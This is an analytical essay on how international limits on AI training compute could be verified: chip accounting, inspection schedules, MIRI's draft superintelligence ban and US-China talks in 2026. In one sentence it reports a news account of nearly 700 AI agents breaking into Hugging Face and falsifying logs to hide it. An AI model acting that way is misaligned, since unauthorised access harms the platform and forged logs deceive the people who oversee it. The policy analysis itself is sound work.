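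The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. NIPP is right that nobody can count "AI", but inspectors can count chips, which it lists among those inputs. The objection is stronger as an argument about motives. A government that regards chips as the basis of its economic power may not want a cap, however well it can be verified. Daley accepts this and adds that a country expecting a lasting lead from AI would have little reason to let others monitor it.

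### Who would know?

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai asked in 2002 who supplies information about treaty compliance. The answer depends partly on whether a violation has victims who can easily notice it and whether their governments share their interest in stopping it. An exporter who has to pay an illegal tariff notices immediately and can complain to a sympathetic government, so trade agreements need few inspectors. People who breathe polluted air may not know which country it came from, so the parties to an air pollution treaty have to pay for monitoring stations.

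A secret training run may harm other countries once somebody uses the model, but not before. Competing developers might notice a suspiciously good product, but a state that had trained a model in secret would probably not sell it. Companies that gave up CFCs under the Montreal Protocol had a commercial reason to report cheats, whereas chip makers profit from selling more chips.

People who take part in a violation can also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes getting information from them through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying. According to the paper, how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the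 chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If only 20 people know and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance is about 2 per cent. These calculations assume that people decide independently, which colleagues under the same threats may not do.

Relying on intelligence agencies has failed before. According to Baker, experts think early nuclear inspections ignored secret sites partly because negotiators expected national agencies to find and report them. Iraq then came close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

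### Faster than missiles, and easier to copy

A state needs years to build a missile force large enough to matter, and years of extra emissions to have much effect on the climate, so other parties usually have time to notice and object. A training run may last only weeks or months. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He would want reports from the chips on their workload during the run, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties the parties had agreed beforehand.

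The damage may also be harder to undo. The Soviet Union could destroy its 1,846 missiles in front of American inspectors. A trained model is a file of numbers, usually called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it to other machines without repeating the training. A government could delete a forbidden model on camera, but it could not prove that no copy remained. A nuclear test is similar in that the scientists keep what they have learned, but a finished model is more immediately useful than test data.

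A state that copied a model's weights in violation of an agreement would still need a great deal of compute to run millions of instances at once, and that might be visible. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. This would help with models that their owners have declared, but not with one that inspectors didn't know about.

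### How a threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable AI systems over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Emissions limits don't have this problem, since a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will warm the planet about as much as one emitted in 2026. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* operations achieves what would originally have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ. With *g* = 3, a cap of 10²⁶ operations allows after two years what would originally have taken 9 × 10²⁶.

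Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. An older OpenAI estimate, based on image recognition, implied a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that he guessed the rate had reached about 4 times a year. All of these figures predate the current generation of models.

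The table shows what such rates would do to a cap of 10²⁶ operations after two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Original compute that the cap now matches | Cap needed to hold performance at the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

Baker suggests updating the cap as algorithms improve, but a lower cap is harder to verify. If a forbidden run once needed 9,000 chips and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years 1,000 similar chips could do the run in the same time. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Inspectors would have to watch many more sites, most of them doing lawful work, and a hidden site could be much smaller.

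This is worse than what happens to most arms limits as they age. More accurate missiles also make a fixed number of warheads more dangerous, as Wiesner warned, but they don't make the warheads easier to hide.

Models can also improve without further training. Daley notes that some gain new abilities when they use more compute on each answer. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial stage of training, which is usually the largest, but expect that governments may later have to regulate subsequent training or the use of finished models. An agreement that covered only the initial stage could fail in the same way as the whaling quotas.

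### Accounting for every chip

The most developed idea for checking a known data centre is compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of what its chips have done, inspectors confirm the record, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days available in a 100-day inspection period. If the operator declares work that used 950,000 of them and inspectors confirm it all, 50,000 chip-days remain unaccounted for. That is too few for a forbidden run if the smallest one needs 200,000.

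But five data centres with the same gap would have 250,000 missing chip-days in total, which is enough if the centres can be used together. Scher and Thiergart think that improvements in distributed training, in which separate sites jointly train one model, could make this a serious problem. The accounts might have to include even groups of about 5,000 chips.

Inspectors would confirm the declared work by repeating some of it. If 5 per cent of the declared pieces of work were false, repeating 60 chosen at random would give them about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false piece (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). They would also have to recognise it as false, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass such checks as an unsolved problem. A developer would not want a rival to see its code and data. The repeated work would therefore have to run in a separate data centre that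 both sides trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Power meters could provide an independent total of compute use. They are less intrusive, but their errors matter in the same way as errors in an emissions inventory. If a meter reading can be wrong by 10 per cent, 100,000 chip-days could go undetected in a total of a million.

Baker and colleagues would add two kinds of device to these checks. Network taps would record the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the operator had declared. Security features inside the chips could record what each chip had done without showing inspectors the model itself. A state would have to trust the manufacturer of either device and might have to replace older chips that lacked secure features.

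Checking the number of operations would not show whether a model was dangerous. If an agreement also required safety tests, inspectors would need to know that the tested model was the one in use. Some chips can run an approved program in a sealed part of their hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this method to be available soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even a perfectly secure test could miss dangers if it asked the wrong questions, and they describe the science of testing models as in its early stages.

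### Which checks are ready?

The checks that need the least technology are closest to being ready. The table combines the judgements of Baker and colleagues with those of Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Where declared chips are | Could start at once if governments gave access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether insiders know of a violation | Fairly simple to set up, but of uncertain effectiveness |
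| National intelligence | Hidden sites and undeclared runs | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check its findings |
| Power meters and repeated work | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Technical problems remain, and both sides need a data centre they trust |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
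| Security features in chips | What each chip has done | Some features are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. They think each method in the last five rows could eventually verify compliance without the others. (They count whistleblowers and interviews separately, which gives them six layers.) Combining the layers would be safer. But they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress and attackers have tried to break them, so these layers are not yet devices that two hostile governments would install.

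The layers may also be less independent than their number suggests, because meters, taps and secure chips all reveal most about sites that inspectors know of. One hidden site full of older chips might escape all three. Finding it would depend on the chip count, spies or a whistleblower. Nuclear inspections in Iraq were similarly weak at detecting sites that inspectors did not know about.

The general picture in published assessments has changed little since November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. They thought one promising version of a secure device could take less than two years to design and test, and that owners could then add it to existing chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes workable approaches, but one of its schemes needs both special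 hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for the confidential calculations. According to the report, there is much less prospect of detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which would probably face severe political obstacles.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They stress that governments must first turn broad goals into specific claims that somebody can check, such as "no run at this site exceeded 10²⁶ operations" rather than "our models are safe". They say the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Agreement among researchers from both countries is encouraging, but it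 does not show that their governments would accept the same inspections.

### As manageable as nuclear verification?

Baker's 2023 study is the best case for optimism. He concluded that suitable preparation could make the main obstacles to verifying a treaty on large training runs no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

On secrecy, he observes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Disclosing the location of a data centre seems tolerable by comparison. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than inspecting nuclear plants, or not much more. He concedes that governments may be less willing to pay, because in 2023 they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

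The lack of precedents for verifying the use of compute is also a problem, but the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. American and Soviet inspectors visited intermediate-range missile bases before long-range ones.

Baker found no known major failure by the strongest verification systems for nuclear materials, missiles and tests. However, there were few known attempts at serious cheating, so these systems have had few real trials. Weaker inspections missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

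His conclusion depends on two preparations, which he calls "tall orders". Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that could expand once there was political will.

Daley doubts that the obstacles can be dealt with one at a time, because improving one part of verification can make another worse. Better software can detect a forbidden run in power readings and chip records, but it can also reveal from the same data how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected state has to consider what a rival might learn from stored records using the software available ten years later. It may therefore hand over less data, which adds to the cycle of doubt and stricter demands.

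The earlier example of inspected sites shows how this could happen. Each site added 0.1 to the chance of detection and gave away 2 units of information, and the inspected state could tolerate losing 10, so it could safely open five sites. Suppose better software raises the gain from each site to 0.12 but also raises the value of the information given away there to 3 units. The state can then safely open only three sites, and the chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.36. In this simple model, better software helps only if it increases detection per site by a larger proportion than it increases the leak.

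Daley's remedy is what he calls "filterability". The system itself would have to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, because inspectors' promises to ignore unrelated information would not be enough. It would also have to let the inspected state check what the inspectors had collected and kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Inspectors also can't stop a rival's intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they already know.

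Daley and Baker disagree less than it may seem. Baker's optimism depends on methods that protect secrets, and Daley considers those methods unproven. If they work as well as the scanner at the Votkinsk missile factory, Daley's cycle would be much weaker. If they don't, Baker's comparison with nuclear plants is too favourable, because a data centre contains many more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Daley also argues for the cycle rather than measuring it. It fits the test ban talks fairly well, but nobody yet knows whether it would dominate in a compute agreement.

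Baker's advice to start with a weak system and improve it is risky for a compute agreement. Nuclear inspectors gained much stronger powers only after the Gulf War of 1991 revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Governments learned from that failure before Iraq had a weapon, but they might not discover the gaps in a compute agreement until somebody had already trained and copied the forbidden model.

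Joint tests could find some of those gaps in advance. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. He thinks an equivalent group for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. Laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Such tests don't require a treaty, so governments could start them while still debating whether they want one.

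## What standard could an agreement on AI compute be ratified on?

A government can ratify an agreement on compute with weak checks if it gives up little, but it needs much stronger checks if a single secret violation could ruin it. Current proposals run from a hotline for AI accidents to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The table gives rough judgements about four possible bargains, starting with the least demanding.

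| Bargain | Significant violation | Cost of one undetected case | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchange of warnings** | Hiding an incident that is spreading to the other country | Less time to respond | Substantial compliance, with hardly any verification |
| **Declared training runs** | Leaving out a run big enough to change a rival's plans | A false picture of the other side's progress | Substantial compliance, with checks on the largest sites |
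| **Cap on training runs** | A run far enough above the cap to produce a dangerous or decisive model | Possibly a permanent lead for the cheater | Detection of significant violations before the run ends |
| **Ban on superintelligence** | Any project that could succeed | On its supporters' premises, everybody's death | Near-certain detection of any project close to success |

An exchange of warnings is easy to accept because a state that receives no warning is no worse off than it would be without the agreement, as long as it doesn't take silence as proof that it is safe. The victim of an incident may also learn of it without a warning. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their activity became public even though they falsified logs to try to hide it.

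Declaring training runs reveals information but doesn't limit what either side can train. An omission from the declarations does the most harm if the other side has slowed its own programme because the declarations reassured it.

Under a cap, the harm from a violation depends on how far the cap is below the level the parties fear. Suppose they think the danger begins at about 10²⁶ operations and set the cap at 10²⁴. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ would break the agreement but would be only one-fiftieth of the level they fear. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a hundredfold margin lasts a little over four years.

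The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted a ban on superintelligence, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, for the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders. A government that agrees has nothing to gain by cheating, so in the deterrence model its *G* is negative and it would comply without inspections. Inspections are for governments that think they could control a superintelligence, and there may be many of these. Scher (2025) notes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that people do not yet universally see AI as dangerous, as they do nuclear weapons.

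### Would inspectors arrive in time?

Nitze's test requires detection early enough to deny the violator its gain, so the length of a training run matters as much as the chance of detecting it. As an illustration, suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

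If inspectors visit every 90 days, they will visit at least three times during the longer run. If the shorter run starts at a random point between visits, the chance of a visit during it is only about 32 per cent (29 ÷ 90).

The assumed speed per chip is realistic for Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. It is about 40 per cent of the H100's peak, which MIRI gives as 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Newer chips are faster, and the table includes one case with chips 2.5 times as fast. The table also shows how quickly the same H100s could break a much lower cap.

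| Size of run | Chips | Duration | Chance of a visit during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 | 289 days | 100 per cent |
| 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 | 29 days | 32 per cent |
| 10²⁶ operations | 100,000, each 2.5 times as fast | 12 days | 13 per cent |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 29 days | 32 per cent |
| 10²⁴ operations | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 3 per cent |

Even 32 per cent overstates the chance of detection if the operator knows the timetable, because the operator can start the 29-day run the day after a visit and finish two months before the next one. Surprise visits would remove that option. If they came at random, once every 90 days on average, they would catch the 29-day run about 27 per cent of the time and the 289-day run about 96 per cent of the time.

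Inspectors also have to arrive early enough for the other parties to act. If those parties need two weeks to force a halt, a visit is useful only in the first 15 days of the 29-day run, and the chance of a visit in that period falls to about 17 per cent. With regular visits to the slower run, inspectors would arrive by day 90 at the latest, and the other parties would have more than six months to respond.

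Continuous monitoring would help most with the fast runs. If power meters and network taps identified a forbidden run within two days, the other parties would have 27 days to respond. However, the methods for recognising such a run are still unproven. Detection within two days would also be too slow for the 2.9-day run if the response took longer than a day.

A cheater will choose the site with the weakest checks, so if detection is 95 per cent likely at declared sites and 20 per cent likely at hidden ones, the figure that matters for deterrence is closer to 20 per cent.

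The fastest runs are also the hardest to hide. Scher says an H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a secret site with 100,000 of them would need as much electricity as a city. The chips would cost about $3 billion at MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. A thousand chips would be much easier to hide but would take almost eight years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand hidden chips could break the limit in a month, and inspectors working to a strict standard would have to find them. If the danger began only at 10²⁶, a government could accept missing some small violations, provided that inspectors were likely to catch a run that large. A low cap is therefore hard to verify strictly, but it gives inspectors more time to detect dangerous violations.

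### What MIRI would accept

MIRI's draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance, hand over their training code and wait for approval from a new international agency. Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site, and would update its register of these chips at least every 90 days.

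The agency would not rely mainly on these written 90-day updates. It would continuously verify how chips were used at the declared sites, with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated calculations. If it decided that these methods could not give "sufficient assurance", the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

MIRI's draft does not specify an acceptable error rate, so there is no figure to compare with the deterrence model's thresholds. But its rule about switching off chips comes close to a standard of perfect verification, because any doubt counts against the owner. Under most arms treaties, the inspected state can carry on after an inconclusive inspection.

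The draft exempts small-scale computing. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations, so a single unmonitored set of that size could not break the cap quickly. A hundred such sets linked together could do it in 18 days. The draft prohibits linking them to evade the limit and restricts research into methods that would make such distributed training easier.

Scher, who works at MIRI and co-wrote the survey of verification methods with Thiergart, is confident that governments could find large data centres and track new chips, because he believes about three factories make nearly all the crucial components. He is unsure about smaller data centres. He thinks checking a ban on research would be "pretty hard" and calls it one of the plan's weak points. The agency could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, but it could not monitor everyone with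 a good idea.

MIRI's proposal would not achieve near-certainty everywhere, even if every party accepted all of it, because it relies partly on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the agency's demand. A run of 10²⁴ operations on 100,000 H100s takes about seven hours, so it would be over by that deadline. The 24-hour rule is much more useful against a slower run at a small hidden site.

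The draft's response to a detected violation is unusually forceful. If a party had credible evidence that another country was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, it could sabotage or bomb the equipment. The party would have to try sanctions and other measures first unless there was no time. The agency's council would review the attack, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate if it met the treaty's conditions.

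Allowing attacks on a cheater's data centres would raise *L*, the cheater's loss, but it would also make false alarms extremely dangerous. The register of chips would also serve as a list of targets, which would worsen the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. American senators would have to consent to a treaty under which a rival might lawfully attack data centres in the United States.

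They would also give up some control over the limits. The agency's director could change the thresholds immediately in an urgent case, and a majority of a 15-member council could keep the change in force. The United States would have a permanent seat but no veto. A procedure like this is probably necessary because a fixed threshold becomes outdated so quickly, but the Senate has never readily let others rewrite American obligations.

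### Letting the monitors raise the alarm

The Uppsala researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose continuous monitoring with inspections as a backstop. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements at the same April 2026 event where Wan and colleagues scored treaties. About 5 per cent of the mechanisms in two-state treaties used inspectors from an international body, compared with 47 per cent in treaties with more members. International inspectors also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to check another.

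For AI, they suggest a global network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when the data looked abnormal or a government asked them to, and would make routine visits to the most important sites.

Some abnormal readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have tended not to demand inspections of a country that a great power protects. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would require a majority of the council to approve each challenge inspection, and members might hesitate to vote against an ally or a major trading partner.

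Automatic triggers would have to be very reliable, though. Suppose monitors watch 500 data centres in one country and each site produces a false alarm on one day in a thousand, or about 183 false alarms a year in total. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections per country each year. If every false alarm led to an inspection, the quota would run out in about 40 days. If analysts could explain nine alarms in ten without a visit, about 18 a year would still need inspections, which is just within the quota. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the trigger settings to later work, but those settings would largely determine which standard the agreement could meet.

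Staffing could be a problem too. International weapons inspectors reportedly earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency whose staff were much less skilled than the people they inspected would probably miss more violations than an estimate based on its equipment would predict.

### Pressure, preparation and doubts about any deal

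A good verification system does not give a government a reason to join an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will reject an agreement to slow AI development if the agreement would leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that binds both countries.

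Threats may put more pressure on China to join an agreement, but they don't make cheating easier to detect. They can help deter cheating if the United States relaxes the pressure when China joins and can quickly restore it after a violation. Export controls on chips would be a slow penalty for a month-long training run, since the cheater would already have the chips it needed.

The United States may also have less leverage than it would like. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including on China's access to them through data centres abroad. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. If so, the restrictions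 still hurt China, but it seems willing to accept the harm to develop its own supply.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would begin with preparations that are worthwhile even if no agreement follows. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to speed up research on verification so that governments that distrust each other could later make a deal. They are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. Their criteria for any policy include that it should cost little if the feared risks never appear and should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

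This reverses the order that Victor criticised in environmental treaties, where governments made their promises first and considered enforcement later. Research on verification also doesn't require China's consent. However, China would have little reason to trust a device that only Americans had designed and tested, so the two countries would eventually have to work on it together.

Fist and colleagues also recommend extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. This is in tension with Goldstein and Salib's prediction that China will not accept permanent second place. A bigger lead gives the United States more to offer, but China then has more reason to suspect that a slowdown is meant to preserve the gap.

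Some doubt that much can be agreed, whatever the verification technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the American and Chinese presidents' September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. He believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up. President Trump described the position of the country in the lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that takes this view will object to any inspection that reveals how its data centres work, however accurately the inspection detects violations.

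### Whether to start small

The disagreement over first steps is mostly about how much time is left. MIRI opposes beginning with measures that only preserve the option of stopping AI development later, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. Scher compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

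Partial compliance is less reassuring when a violation can't be undone. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody attempts a catastrophic training run, and a treaty's inspectors stop 90 per cent of attempts. Most diplomats would call that treaty a success, but the chance of the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would still be about 10 per cent over 20 years (1 − 0.995²⁰).

But without inspections, and with just as many attempts, the chance would be about 64 per cent. These inputs are invented, and a treaty might also change how often people try. Still, the example shows why an irreversible violation is a reason to improve a ban that misses some violations, but not by itself a reason to reject one. Rejecting the ban would make sense if it led governments to drop other protections that worked better, or if waiting slightly longer would produce a much stronger agreement.

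An exchange of warnings would leave the 64 per cent almost unchanged. If MIRI's view of the danger is correct, it is right that modest duties can't substitute for a ban. The argument for modest duties is that they may make stronger agreements possible, but its strength depends on how long that would take. Nuclear inspections developed over decades. If governments have only a few years, a series of small agreements may not lead to the important one in time.

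Still, some modest duties would be useful on almost any view. MIRI's ban, a looser cap and a system of declarations would all need a confidential register of large data centres, and the register would not require anyone to stop training. Governments could use it to learn how many chips they cannot account for, and could test monitoring equipment at a few sites. MIRI itself is working on proposals for governments that prefer smaller steps.

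A register could be ratified on a standard of substantial compliance, because a few chips missing from it would not endanger the other parties while they were free to continue their own work. If the parties later added a cap, they would rely on the register to decide whether it was safe to hold back, and an error that had been harmless could become significant. A clause requiring a new assessment of verification before each stronger duty took effect would let the Senate approve the first stage without accepting its standard for the later ones.

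### What governments have agreed so far

No arrangement in force by late November 2026 limits compute or gives one country the right to inspect another's data centres. The US–China channel for AI incidents comes closest to the first bargain. The two governments announced it after the September summit, along with a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

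The White House gave no date for the channel to start. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments had not settled which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent had said a few days before the announcement that the two sides still needed to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers. Until they settle these questions, neither side can say what would count as a failure to warn.

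Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist and colleagues. A warning that took three days to reach Washington might reach China too late to stop a cyberattack from spreading, but it could still help China find the damage.

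The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary arrangement, without legal force, between Trump and six American technology companies. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. The auditors might learn a lot about a company's safety practices, but the accord does not oblige anyone to share their findings with China, so it can't serve as verification between the United States and China.

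When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

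TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. In Greene's terms, the promise is low in both monitorability and assessability. A satellite can't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it, and without an agreed definition, even a full record of the decision might not show whether the promise was kept.

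On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would hold back American innovation, but does not report what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would begin. At the Shenzhen summit he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Unless he changes his mind, the guardrails are more likely to resemble the incident channel than a cap on training runs.
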